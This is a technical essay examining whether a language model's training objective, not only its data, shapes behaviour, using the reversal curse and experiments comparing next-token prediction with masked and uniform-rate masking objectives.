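# Same Training Data, Different Objectives: When the Loss Function Changes What a Model Learns

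## What it means to change the objective and keep the data

The data-dominance claim is that a neural network's behavior comes almost entirely from the examples used to train it. A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss, a score computed on the examples. Besides the examples, the builder chooses an architecture (how the function is laid out), an optimizer (the rule for changing the weights) and a training objective, which determines what the network has to predict and which parts of each example are hidden while it predicts. Under the data-dominance claim, these other choices affect only how efficiently the network learns from the examples.

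James Betker (2023) argues in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* that, given the same dataset, enough weights and enough training time, pretty much every model "converges to the same point". Betker had noticed how similar the runs were while training generative models at OpenAI for almost a year. He reports that large image generators built from convolutions produced the same pictures as those built from transformers, and that generators that emit an image piece by piece produced the same pictures as diffusion models, which start from noise and clean it up. Betker concluded that a model's behavior is "determined by your dataset, nothing else", and that names like ChatGPT or Claude refer to a dataset, not to a set of weights.

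The post describes working experience in a few paragraphs and gives no measurements. It rules out architecture, optimizer choices and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) by name, but never mentions the loss. Still, its phrase "nothing else" includes the loss, and so does its comparison of piece-by-piece generators with diffusion models, because the two train on different losses.

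### Three strengths of the claim

"Nothing else" and "converges to the same point" are different claims, and there is a weaker one that is easier to defend than either.

The strict form of the claim takes "nothing else" literally. It predicts that two networks trained on the same examples behave the same, whatever else differs between them, so a single pair that behaves differently refutes it. Such pairs occur even when the objective is the same. Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that when models with 1.3 billion weights were trained on 100 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) with eight different seeds, their accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly. Substantial variation remained in further runs that kept the data order fixed and changed only the starting weights, though a few measures,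 such as the commonsense test HellaSwag, held fairly steady. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes the same problem in medical imaging, clinical risk prediction and other practical systems, where one training pipeline can produce many predictors that have equally good test scores but behave very differently in use.

A defender can reasonably answer that these networks were too small or that training stopped too early. But this answer replaces the strict form of the claim with the convergence form, which holds that networks trained on the same dataset approach the same behavior as capacity and training increase. Under the convergence form, two networks may differ now, but the gap between them should shrink with scale. A gap that stays the same or widens would count against it, as would a mathematical argument that the two networks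 converge to different behavior.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tracked how far apart the predictions of models with different random seeds were during training. They used language models of 14 to 410 million weights, with five seeds per size, and compared predictions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. The predictions converged early on, while the models did little more than match word frequencies. They diverged sharply as the models began to use context, then slowly converged again, with the larger models converging faster. The smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started. By the end of training, models agreed well on frequent words and function words, but agreed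 less on infrequent tokens than they had at random initialization. Infrequent tokens probably carry many of the facts about particular people and places.

The convergence form therefore has some support at small scale, for models trained with different random seeds. The reasoning behind it is that models that fit the distribution of their data perfectly would all make the same predictions, as Fehlauer and colleagues note. This reasoning depends almost entirely on the fit being perfect, because a change of objective can change the predictions when it is not.

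The comparative form of the claim is only that data explain more of the variation between models than other choices do, so the objective can still matter. Refuting it would require showing that a change of loss moves behavior more than a realistic change of dataset does, and the result will depend on which datasets and losses are compared. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known kind of support. Across more than 6,000 saved models, pretraining data had by far the largest effect on how training loss translates into test loss. But all of these models were next-token predictors, so the study did not vary the objective.

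Which form holds matters to anyone who wants to predict a model's behavior from how it was trained. Under the strict form, an auditor needs only the dataset. Under the convergence form, the dataset is nearly enough, provided the model is large and well trained. Under the comparative form, the auditor can start with the dataset but also needs to ask about the loss. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) makes the link between data and behavior central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. It argues that standard testing gives too little assurance, because two networks can perform equally well on the training set but compute their outputs in essentially different ways and therefore generalize differently. If the objective helps determine which of those networks training produces, inspecting the data alone also gives too little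 assurance.

### The two standard losses for text

A language model takes a text as a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and outputs $p(x \mid c)$, the probability of token $x$ given the context $c$. Its predictions are usually scored with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that occurred. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 1/3 gives $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, and a probability of 1/100 gives about 4.6.

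Most of these models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector of numbers for each position in the text. In each layer, an operation called attention updates that vector with information from other positions. The attention mask determines which positions can supply that information. A causal mask allows only the current and earlier positions, while a bidirectional mask allows all positions. A decoder is a transformer that uses a causal mask and produces text one token at a time. An encoder uses a bidirectional mask and turns a whole text into vectors, called the network's representation of the text, for another program to use.

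Pretraining is the long initial run on a large body of unlabeled text, and fine-tuning is a later, shorter run on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) also describes adapting an encoder by freezing its weights and training only a classifier on top, which takes less computation. When that classifier is linear, meaning it takes weighted sums of the numbers in the encoder's representation, it is called a linear probe. Researchers use its accuracy to judge what information is easy to extract from the representation.

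Causal language modeling (CLM), the standard way to train a decoder, adds up the cost of predicting every token from the tokens before it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLM}}(x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights. Masked language modeling (MLM), the standard way to train an encoder, picks a random set $M$ of positions, replaces the tokens there with a placeholder, and adds up the cost of recovering only those tokens:

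$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}}(x) = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid \tilde{x})$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the text with the placeholders in it. The formulas follow Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, who hide each token independently with a fixed probability, between 20% and 50% depending on the run.

Xiao and Zhu use the sentence "The early bird catches the worm" as an example. CLM trains the network to predict "bird" from "The early", then "catches" from "The early bird", and so on to the end. MLM might hide "early" and "worm" and train the network to recover both from "The _ bird catches the _". So MLM trains the network to predict "early" using the later word "bird", whereas CLM uses the same sentence only to predict words from earlier ones.

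### Losses that disagree about the best answer

Two losses can have different optima. When they do, the best prediction depends on the loss even if the data distribution is known exactly, so collecting more data cannot remove the difference.

The textbook case is a forecast that has to be a single number. On average, reporting the mean of the distribution minimizes squared error, and reporting the median minimizes absolute error. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) illustrates this with a simulated asset whose daily value is the square of a normally distributed variable with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The mean of that value is $\sigma^2$, and the median is $0.455\sigma^2$. Under relative error, the size of the miss divided by the forecast, the best report is $2.366\sigma^2$. In a run of 100,000 simulated forecasts, a statistician who used the true variance and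 reported the true mean each time scored 0.97 on absolute error, slightly worse than the 0.96 of a "pessimist" who forecast 0.05 every day. The statistician had enough data but reported the mean, which does not minimize absolute error here.

This refutes the convergence form of the claim if it is taken literally to cover any loss. Contrastive and reconstruction objectives for training neural networks on images also have different optima. But Betker was writing about generative models, and a fair reading restricts the claim to losses that are lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of its data.

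Cross-entropy over whole sequences is such a loss. Write $P$ for the true distribution of texts and $P_\theta$ for the model's. As Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, set out, the expected loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = H(P) + D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(P)$ depends only on the data. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if $P_\theta = P$. Any model that reaches the minimum therefore matches the data exactly, and any two such models match each other. This is the best theoretical case I can see for the convergence form.

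That argument holds for any order of prediction. By the chain rule of probability, $p(x_1, x_2) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1) = p(x_2)\,p(x_1 \mid x_2)$, so forward and backward models split up the same quantity. Papadopoulos and colleagues illustrate this with the 81 products of two single digits, written as $3 \times 4 = 12$. Forwards, each factor adds $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ to the loss and the digits of the answer add nothing. Backwards, the 2 adds 1.91, the 1 adds 1.10, the 4 adds 1.39 and the 3 adds nothing. The total is 4.4 in both directions, although the forward network has to multiply and the backward one has to factor.

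Real networks come close to this ideal. The same team trained one architecture of about 405 million weights in both directions, with identical settings, and got final losses on English of 2.88 forwards and 2.902 backwards. The gap was wider on French, with losses of 2.788 forwards and 2.862 backwards.

### Losses that agree on the whole and train different parts

Two networks with nearly equal total losses can behave very differently, because the loss doesn't score every output a network can produce. Even a tiny dataset can show this.

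Suppose there are three people, $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$, and each has one description, $B_1$, $B_2$ and $B_3$. The training text consists of three equally common two-token sentences, $A_1B_1$, $A_2B_2$ and $A_3B_3$, always with the name first. Left-to-right training minimizes

$$-\ln p(A_i) - \ln p(B_i \mid A_i)$$

averaged over the sentences. The best a network can do is to give each name probability 1/3 and then, once the name is there, to give the right description probability 1. The loss is then $\ln 3 + 0 \approx 1.10$, which equals the entropy of the data, so no model can go lower.

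Now ask who fits description $B_1$. The network's forward probabilities, put through Bayes' rule, leave no doubt:

$$p(A_1 \mid B_1) = \frac{p(B_1 \mid A_1)\,p(A_1)}{p(B_1)} = \frac{1 \times 1/3}{1/3} = 1$$

But a network does not run Bayes' rule on itself when it receives a prompt. It computes an output for the input $B_1$, and in training $B_1$ never appeared as a context with a name to predict after it. Two networks can therefore look like this:

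| | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| $p(A_1)$ at the start of a sentence | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| $p(B_1 \mid A_1)$ | 1 | 1 |
| Training loss | $\ln 3$ | $\ln 3$ |
| Probability of $A_1$ when the prompt is $B_1$ | 1 | 1/3 |
| Loss on that reverse question | 0 | $\ln 3$ |

Network Q guesses among the three names even though its training loss is perfect. The loss would still not distinguish P from Q if we added a million more copies of the three sentences or more weights. In one sense Q does contain the answer, because a user could identify $A_1$ by querying Q with each name in turn and seeing which one makes $B_1$ likely. But asking the question directly produces an output that training did not constrain.

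*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) argues that next-token training raises the probability of $b$ given $a$ but ensures nothing about the probability of $a$ given $b$. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) generalize this argument in *The Factorization Curse*. A text of $D$ tokens can be predicted in $D!$ orders, all equivalent by the chain rule, but a model can be optimal in the order used in training and poor in another. In their example, a list of soccer players always gives the name before the statistics. A model may memorize the list perfectly and still make up an answer when a user gives the statistics and asks for the name.

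This doesn't prove that a real network will end up like Q, because the loss also permits P, and the architecture or the optimizer might favor P. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied what gradient descent, the standard optimizer, does in a very simple model. In the simplest version, one weight holds the strength of the link from token $i$ to token $j$, and a separate weight holds the strength of the link from $j$ to $i$. Training on "$i$ then $j$" raises the first weight but not the second. They proved that the training loss can become arbitrarily small while the loss on the reversed pair stays large, even when the training set shows every other pair in both orders. Full-size language models do often fail on reversed facts, a problem called the reversal curse.

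Masked training on the same three sentences scores different outputs. When the name in $A_1B_1$ is hidden, the network has to recover $A_1$ from "_ $B_1$", and the loss is zero only if it gives $A_1$ probability 1. This directly trains the link from description to name. But Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, caution that the reverse question puts the blank after the description. "_ is $B$" and "$B$ is _" are different inputs, and the masked loss alone does not explain why learning one should help with the other.

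A narrower version of the convergence form can survive all this. If a dataset is rich enough that every question anyone will ask the model also occurs, in the same form, as a prediction the loss scores, then a perfect fit determines every answer. How much ordinary text meets that condition is an empirical question.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To attribute a difference in behavior to the objective, an experimenter has to rule out other causes. For a long time, comparisons of encoders with decoders did not do this. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) criticizes earlier studies for comparing models that differed in number of weights, training recipe and dataset. Its Ettin suite pairs an encoder with a decoder of the same shape at sizes from 17 million to 1 billion weights, both trained on the same data of up to 2 trillion tokens.

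The models should see the same examples in the same order. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues showed all their models the same sequence of samples, and Weller and colleagues released their batch order so that others can check what a model had read by any point. Each objective also needs runs with several random seeds, because a single run per objective cannot distinguish an effect of the loss from luck. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) examined 50 pretraining runs that differed in initial weights and data order. Most behaved very consistently, but a few were outliers, and in a two-run comparison an outlier would look like an effect of the loss.

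Models trained with equal compute on the same text can still get different amounts of training signal. In the main runs of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, every model trained for 42,000 steps on about 100 billion tokens. A causal model gets a scored prediction at nearly every token, while a masked model with 40% of tokens hidden gets about 40 billion scored predictions in total. Matching the signal would mean giving the masked model more text. The final losses can't be compared directly either, because recovering a word from the context on both sides is a different task from predicting it from the left. Both models therefore have to be evaluated on a separate test under the same conditions.

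The attention mask is the hardest thing to hold fixed, because causal language modeling uses it to hide the token the model has to predict. Without the mask, the model could read that token from the input, and the task would be trivial. The encoder and decoder in each Ettin pair therefore differ in both the loss and the mask, and a gap between them could come from either.

*WeDLM* (2025) points out that recovering hidden tokens does not require bidirectional attention. Each hidden position needs access to all the visible tokens, which a model with a standard causal mask can be arranged to provide. One comparison in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) keeps both the causal mask and next-token prediction but changes what comes before the text. For a fact "A > B", the network first reads a copy with A blanked out, "_ > B", and then has to produce "A > B". The attention mask therefore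 cannot explain any difference from plain next-token training. But B now comes before A in what the network reads, so a strict reader could object that this experiment changed the data.

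## The reversal curse: facts learned in one direction only

A language model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" may be able to say who Tereshkova was but still fail to name the first woman in space. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* and tested for it with facts that no model could have seen before.

### The founding experiments

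GPT-4 invented the facts, for instance that a Daphne Barrington directed something called *A Journey Through Time*. Thirty facts always had the name before the description, and another thirty always had the description before the name. A third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that a model could pick up the pattern that facts come either way round. Every fact had 30 paraphrases in each order it appeared in. The team fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, on the whole collection and then asked about the one-way facts in new wording. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, gave these results:

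| Order in training | Correct when asked in the same order | Correct when asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50% score is low partly because answers had to match word for word, which is harder with a long description than with a name.

A model that scores zero could still have learned something in the reverse direction, if the right name had become more likely without becoming its top answer. So Berglund and colleagues compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random wrong name from the same set. Across twelve fine-tuned models (three runs at each of four sizes), they found no significant difference. In eleven of the twelve, the correct name was on average slightly less likely than the random one. That pattern is weak evidence of a real difference, since all the runs used the same thirty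 facts, but there is no sign of a weak reverse link that more training might strengthen.

The failure persisted at every model size from 350 million to 175 billion weights, at every learning rate and batch size tried, and in Llama, a family of models from Meta. The paraphrases and two-way examples, which were meant to help, did not. Enlarging the dataset from 3,600 documents to 40,000 did not help either. A small GPT-3 trained on the larger dataset scored 99.9% on description-first facts in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse. Prompt tuning, which adjusts a few artificial input vectors and leaves the network's weights unchanged, also failed.

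Berglund and colleagues also ran an experiment with instructions instead of facts. They trained some Llama models on instructions of the form "Answer [question] with [answer]", and others on "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]", which has the same content but puts the answer before the question. They then gave the models the question alone. Models trained on the question-first form gave the prescribed answer more than 80% of the time, while the others did so less than 7% of the time, which the researchers attributed to chance.

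The best-known result in "The Reversal Curse" concerns real people and is weaker evidence. When asked for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, GPT-4 named them 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given each of these parents and asked for their child, it named the celebrity for only 33% of them, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, GPT-4 could identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him when asked for her son.

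The GPT-4 result is only suggestive, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in the model's training text. The test also exaggerates the gap because it included only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in one direction. With pairs chosen this way, even a model with patchy memory and no directional bias would have done worse in the other direction. Berglund and colleagues were also concerned that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, so they repeated the test on Llama models without such training. These models were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

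### The same failure in pretraining

Models learn most of their facts in pretraining, not from a few thousand synthetic sentences at the end. In an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, published within days of Berglund's paper, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li therefore trained models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gives the person's name first, then six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. For half of the people, the models also trained on reverse questions with their answers, such as who was born on a given date in Princeton. Allen-Zhu and Li then tested the models on the same kinds of questions about the other half.

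Accuracy on reverse questions was close to zero, even for the easiest version, which supplied all six attributes and asked only for a first name. It stayed there when each person had five differently worded biographies with the sentences shuffled, although models trained on such data answered forward questions with over 96% accuracy. Datasets 50 times larger and models 5.5 times larger made no difference. Accuracy improved only when Allen-Zhu and Li moved the name after some of the attributes in the training text, and they acknowledge that the question is then no longer a reverse one.

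In these experiments, the models were trained on reverse questions and answers about 50,000 people and still could not answer such questions about anyone else. This result addresses an obvious objection to the GPT-3 study, that thirty facts stated in both directions are too few to teach a model that facts can be reversed.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, reached the same result without training any new models. An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if a given text were added to its training data. The researchers applied this method to pretrained models of up to 52 billion weights. In one test, the prompt was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" and the continuation was an invented name, Zorald Pfaff. Training sentences that mentioned the office before Pfaff had a high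 estimated influence, however they were worded. The influence was much lower when Pfaff came first, and it stayed the same when the researchers deleted the office from the sentence, so the remaining influence came from the name alone rather than the fact.

Translation showed the same effect. For a prompt that asks for a Mandarin translation of an English text, a training passage with English lines followed by their Mandarin translations had an influence of 0.116. With the lines in the opposite order, the influence was 0.030, not far above the 0.020 of a passage with no English. These are estimates of small changes around the finished weights, and Grosse and colleagues caution that a model might generalize across word order by some route that the method cannot detect. Their evidence is most useful in combination with the biographies, because the method is indirect but the models had gone through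 ordinary pretraining.

### How training on one order leaves the other untouched

Zhu and colleagues also prove their result about one-way links for a one-layer transformer, where readers can follow the arithmetic.

Take sentences of three tokens. "A → B" might mean that A is the parent of B, and "B ← A" that B is the child of A. To predict the third token, this network draws on the first one through a table of numbers $Y$, with a row and a column for each of the $M$ tokens in the vocabulary. The entry $Y_{A,B}$ measures how strongly an A at the start of the sentence favors a B at the end. The prediction is

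$$p(x \mid x_1, x_2) = \frac{e^{Y_{x_1,x}}}{\sum_{x'} e^{Y_{x_1,x'}}}$$

so it depends only on the row that belongs to the first token. At the start of training every entry is zero, and every token has probability $1/M$.

One step of gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss for "A → B", with learning rate $\eta$, raises $Y_{A,B}$ by $\eta\,(1 - p(B))$ and lowers every other entry in row A by $\eta$ times the probability of that entry's token. With a vocabulary of 800, the first step adds about $0.999\,\eta$ to $Y_{A,B}$ and subtracts about $0.001\,\eta$ from each other entry in the row. With more steps, the probability of B after "A →" approaches 1.

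Training on "A → B" changes only row A, because the network always predicts B from A. Row B never changes, so $Y_{B,A}$ stays at zero however long training continues. Given "B ←", the network therefore assigns A the same probability as any other token, 1/800.

The proof assumes that the table starts at exactly zero, each entity is a single token, each sentence has three tokens, training takes one sentence at a time, and the middle token does not attend to itself. Because of the last assumption, the arrow has no effect on the prediction, so this network could not learn that "←" is the inverse of "→" however many pairs it saw in both orders. The setup therefore rules out that kind of generalization from the start. The proof also treats the entries of $Y$ as separate adjustable numbers, whereas a real transformer computes them from shared vectors, so changing one entry moves others a little.

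To test whether the result holds outside the proof, Zhu and colleagues trained a 24-layer GPT-2-style transformer, which can use the arrow. The training data included 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in only one order. Across ten random seeds, the model's predictions for the missing order of those 60 pairs were no better than a uniform guess. The reverse links in the trained network had strengths close to zero.

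Grosse and colleagues suggest that depth does not help because a network's lower layers are the first to process a name it reads, while its top layers have to assemble the prediction of a name. These layers do not share weights, so training that changes how the network reads a name does not directly change how it produces that name.

### Why the failure disappears when the fact is in the prompt

Berglund and colleagues also put each invented fact into GPT-3's prompt, after three worked examples, and asked for it in reverse. Even the smallest version got at least 96% right, and the larger ones made no mistakes. So these models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt.

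In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the documents in Berglund's dataset. They either fine-tuned the model on the documents or placed them all in its prompt. They then gave the model a description and compared the probabilities it assigned to four names. Accuracy was nearly perfect with the documents in the prompt and nearly zero after fine-tuning, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

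The score was below chance because the dataset also contains celebrities whose names come after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model always preferred one of those names, whatever the description was. Training had taught it which names occur as answers, but not which description goes with which name when the name had always come first.

The two routes require different things of the network. If the prompt contains "Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*" and then asks who directed it, the name is already in the context, and the network needs only a general procedure for finding the name that goes with a title and copying it. Ordinary pretraining rewards that procedure because documents often state a fact one way and later return to it the other way. An article might introduce Tereshkova as the first woman in space and later begin a sentence with "As the first woman in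 space", after which the loss scores the prediction of her name. When the prompt contains only the question, the network has no name to copy and needs a stored link from the title to the name. This explanation follows from how the loss works, but Lampinen and colleagues measured the gap without testing its cause.

The advantage of prompting over fine-tuning was smaller with invented words, as in "femp are more dangerous than glon". And when the facts belonged to a larger hierarchy of animals and objects, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals. Other sentences in the hierarchy can provide an indirect link, since a model trained on both "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" has some basis for linking eagles back to birds. Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model.

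Very small models also seem to lack the copying procedure. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) reports that GPT-2 strongly prefers the wrong name in reversed father-and-son sentences, even when the prompt states the relation. The smallest GPT-3 is not much larger than some versions of GPT-2, so the three worked examples may partly explain its near-perfect score.

### How far current models still fail

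A 2026 survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, still lists the reversal curse as a representative failure of language models. The best recent measurement comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), in which Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each fact links two things. In a direct question, the model is given the one that the Wikipedia text mentions first and must name the second. A reverse question swaps them. To avoid mistaking ignorance of a fact for a failure of direction, the team considered only facts that a model had stored, meaning that it could complete the original passage or answer a question placed right after it.

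When the models had to answer immediately, all but one did worse on reverse questions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. When it could generate reasoning text before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

The 9-point gap is much smaller than the 97-point gap in the GPT-3 experiment, but it doesn't show that newer models have mostly learned to reverse facts. Wikipedia facts appear elsewhere on the web, often in the other order, and a model trained on both orders doesn't need to reverse them. The reverse questions also contain extra clues. For example, many films premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so the question about one of them names its director, which gives the model a second way to identify the title.

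The reversal curse still appears when experimenters control the order in which facts are presented. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained model of 1 billion weights on facts in one order and got a success rate near zero when they tested it in the other. The model is small by current standards, so this result doesn't show how the largest models would handle facts they had only ever seen in one order.

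Calderon and colleagues go further and argue that the models store the association in both directions but fail to recall it. Their evidence is that reverse questions are no longer harder when they are multiple-choice. The reverse version was easier for nine of the 13 models, and there was little difference for the other four.

But a multiple-choice question includes the right name among the options, so the forward link is enough to answer it. Even with the toy network Q, a user can find the right name by trying each option in turn, and a model choosing among four names could be doing the equivalent. The multiple-choice scores therefore show that the network stores the fact in some form, as Q does, but not that it stores the fact in both directions.

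Reasoning may help in a similar way, since a model that writes before it answers can put candidate names into its own context and then use what it has stored about each. Calderon and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that models built for reasoning had failed to recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps models recall facts they have already stored.

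*Physics of Language Models* reports that GPT-4, given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. Bible verses, unlike sentences in a novel, are numbered, so GPT-4 could find the preceding verse by writing down the current verse's number, subtracting one, and reciting the verse with that number. This works because many copies of the Bible on the web have numbers both before and after the verses.

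These results also bear on the narrower version of the convergence form, which holds only if the training text already covers every question people will ask. Web text comes fairly close to doing so for prominent facts. Obscure facts are more likely to appear in only one order, so we would expect the failure to persist for them.

### When "A is B" does not license "B is A"

One objection is that models are right not to reverse what they read. Reversing "John is tall" gives "tall is John", which is not a sensible sentence, and if someone asks for a tall person, John is only one of many possible answers. Zhu and colleagues use this example to warn that a loss that treats both directions alike could teach a model to produce nonsense.

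The objection does not apply to the main experiments, although it is right about grammar. "A is B" is shorthand in this literature. According to Jeon and colleagues, the important question is whether a model can answer a valid reverse question whose answer follows from the fact it learned. Each of Berglund's descriptions fits only one person, and Calderon and colleagues used web searches to remove questions with more than one answer. Some of the biography questions, such as those that give only a birth date, fit several people, but a model with any reverse link would still get a fair number of them right.

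Models' failure to reverse facts seems to come from word order rather than from a misunderstanding of inverse relations. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reached this conclusion by training models on artificial facts designed to separate the two explanations.

Berglund and colleagues raise a subtler form of the objection themselves. Language models learn to predict what people write, not what is true, so failing to output a logical consequence is not strictly a failure of logic. Berglund and colleagues answer that the models also fail at prediction. People often repeat a fact with its parts in a different order, so when a text contains "A is B", "B is A" is more likely to appear somewhere than a sentence that pairs B with a random name. A good predictor would raise the probability of "B is A" accordingly, but the fine-tuned GPT-3 models did not raise it at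 all.

The best defense of the data-dominance claim is that every training experiment described here used next-token prediction and varied the order of the text. Moving the name after the attributes fixed the failure in the biographies, and in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, exposure to both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly equal. On that evidence alone, the failure could be due to missing data. To show that the objective matters, an experimenter has to leave "A is B" unchanged and change the loss so that the model must predict A from B, as masked training does. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* finds that models answer reverse questions only when training includes a signal to predict A from B.

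## Objectives that train both directions of a fact

Kitouni and colleagues ran this kind of test with several objectives. They treat the reversal curse as one case of a broader failure, the factorization curse. Let $\sigma_0$ be the order in which a model learned to predict the $D$ tokens of a text, and $\sigma$ some other order. The model suffers from the factorization curse if

$$\prod_{t=1}^{D} p_\theta(x_{\sigma(t)} \mid x_{\sigma(<t)}) \neq \prod_{t=1}^{D} p_\theta(x_{\sigma_0(t)} \mid x_{\sigma_0(<t)})$$

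where $x_{\sigma(<t)}$ stands for the tokens that come earlier in the order $\sigma$.

### Hiding a random share of each text

One remedy is to train on every order. Suppose training picks a random order for each text and scores the prediction of each token from those before it in that order. At any point $m$ tokens are still hidden, and the next one is equally likely to be any of them. The network can therefore predict all the hidden tokens at once, and training can average the costs. This amounts to masked language modeling with a varying share of hidden tokens, or uniform-rate masking:

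$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}}(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{m}\,\mathbb{E}_{M}\left[\frac{D}{m}\sum_{i \in M} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid \tilde{x})\right]$$

Here $m$ takes each value from 1 to $D$ with equal probability, $M$ is a random set of $m$ positions, and $\tilde{x}$ is the text with those positions hidden. The factor $D/m$ turns the sum into an average and scales it up to the length of the text.

This loss can separate the toy networks P and Q, which next-token training could not. For the two-token sentence $A_1B_1$, it is the average over the two possible orders:

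$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[-\ln p(A_1) - \ln p(B_1 \mid A_1)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[-\ln p(B_1) - \ln p(A_1 \mid B_1)\right]$$

Suppose both networks give each description probability 1/3 when the whole sentence is hidden. Network P then has a loss of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. If Q guesses evenly among the three names when the name before $B_1$ is hidden, its loss is $1.5 \ln 3 \approx 1.65$, which training can reduce.

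Kitouni and colleagues first compared the objectives on a retrieval task with artificial tokens. Each item paired a key with a value, both several tokens long, and no two items shared tokens. The networks trained on all the pairs and some of the questions. They then had to answer the remaining questions, which asked for the value paired with a key (forward) or the key paired with a value (backward).

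| Objective | Forward accuracy | Backward accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 100% | 0% |
| Next-token, on the text and its token-by-token reversal | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed-rate masking | 21% | 22% |
| Uniform-rate masking | 100% | 100% |

Reversing the tokens doesn't help because it also reverses the tokens within each name. If the key is $t_0t_1$ and the value is $t_2t_3$, the reversed text reads $t_3t_2 : t_1t_0$, but the backward question supplies $t_2t_3$ and the correct answer is $t_0t_1$. Reversing whole entities solves the task, but someone has to mark where each entity starts and ends, and it changes the training data rather than the objective.

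Fixed-rate masking has a related problem with entities of several tokens. At a masking rate of 15%, all four tokens of a four-token name are hidden together with probability $0.15^4$, about once in 2,000 examples. When any of the name is hidden, part of it usually stays visible, so the network can complete "Daphne _" from "Daphne" without using the description. Uniform-rate masking hides all four tokens with probability $\int_0^1 r^4\,dr$, or one in five. Kitouni and colleagues add that a network trained to fill in 15% of a text may do badly at generating a long stretch, which would explain why fixed-rate masking also failed on forward questions.

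A network could score 100% in both directions by treating every relation as symmetric. To check for this, the team trained networks on chains of the form "A ⟹ B ⟹ C", where a question about B has a different answer in each direction. Networks trained with uniform-rate masking again scored 100% both ways and never gave the answer that symmetry would imply. Networks trained on next-token prediction with entity-reversed text gave that wrong answer 44% of the time, unless markers set off the reversed passages. So training in both directions doesn't have to produce the nonsensical reversals that some critics expected.

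The gains shrink as the text becomes more realistic. On biographies of 10,000 invented people, next-token training and uniform-rate masking both reached 100% when the model was given a name and asked for the birth date. When it was given the birth date and asked for the name, next-token training scored 0% and masking scored 68%. Masking's backward score was still rising long after its forward score had reached 100%.

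The third test, WikiReversal, uses real Wikipedia passages and includes only questions about facts whose order in the passage is known. Networks with 100 million weights, trained from scratch, answered 4.3% of backward questions correctly after next-token training and 7.9% after uniform-rate masking. But forward accuracy was lower with masking, at 11% compared with 14%. Predicting any part of a text from any other part is harder than predicting the next token, and this seems to reduce a small network's forward accuracy. Mistral 7B, a much larger pretrained next-token model, scored 21% forward and 5.2% backward after fine-tuning on the same passages. Its backward score was about the same before fine-tuning, so it seems to have learned almost nothing in that direction.

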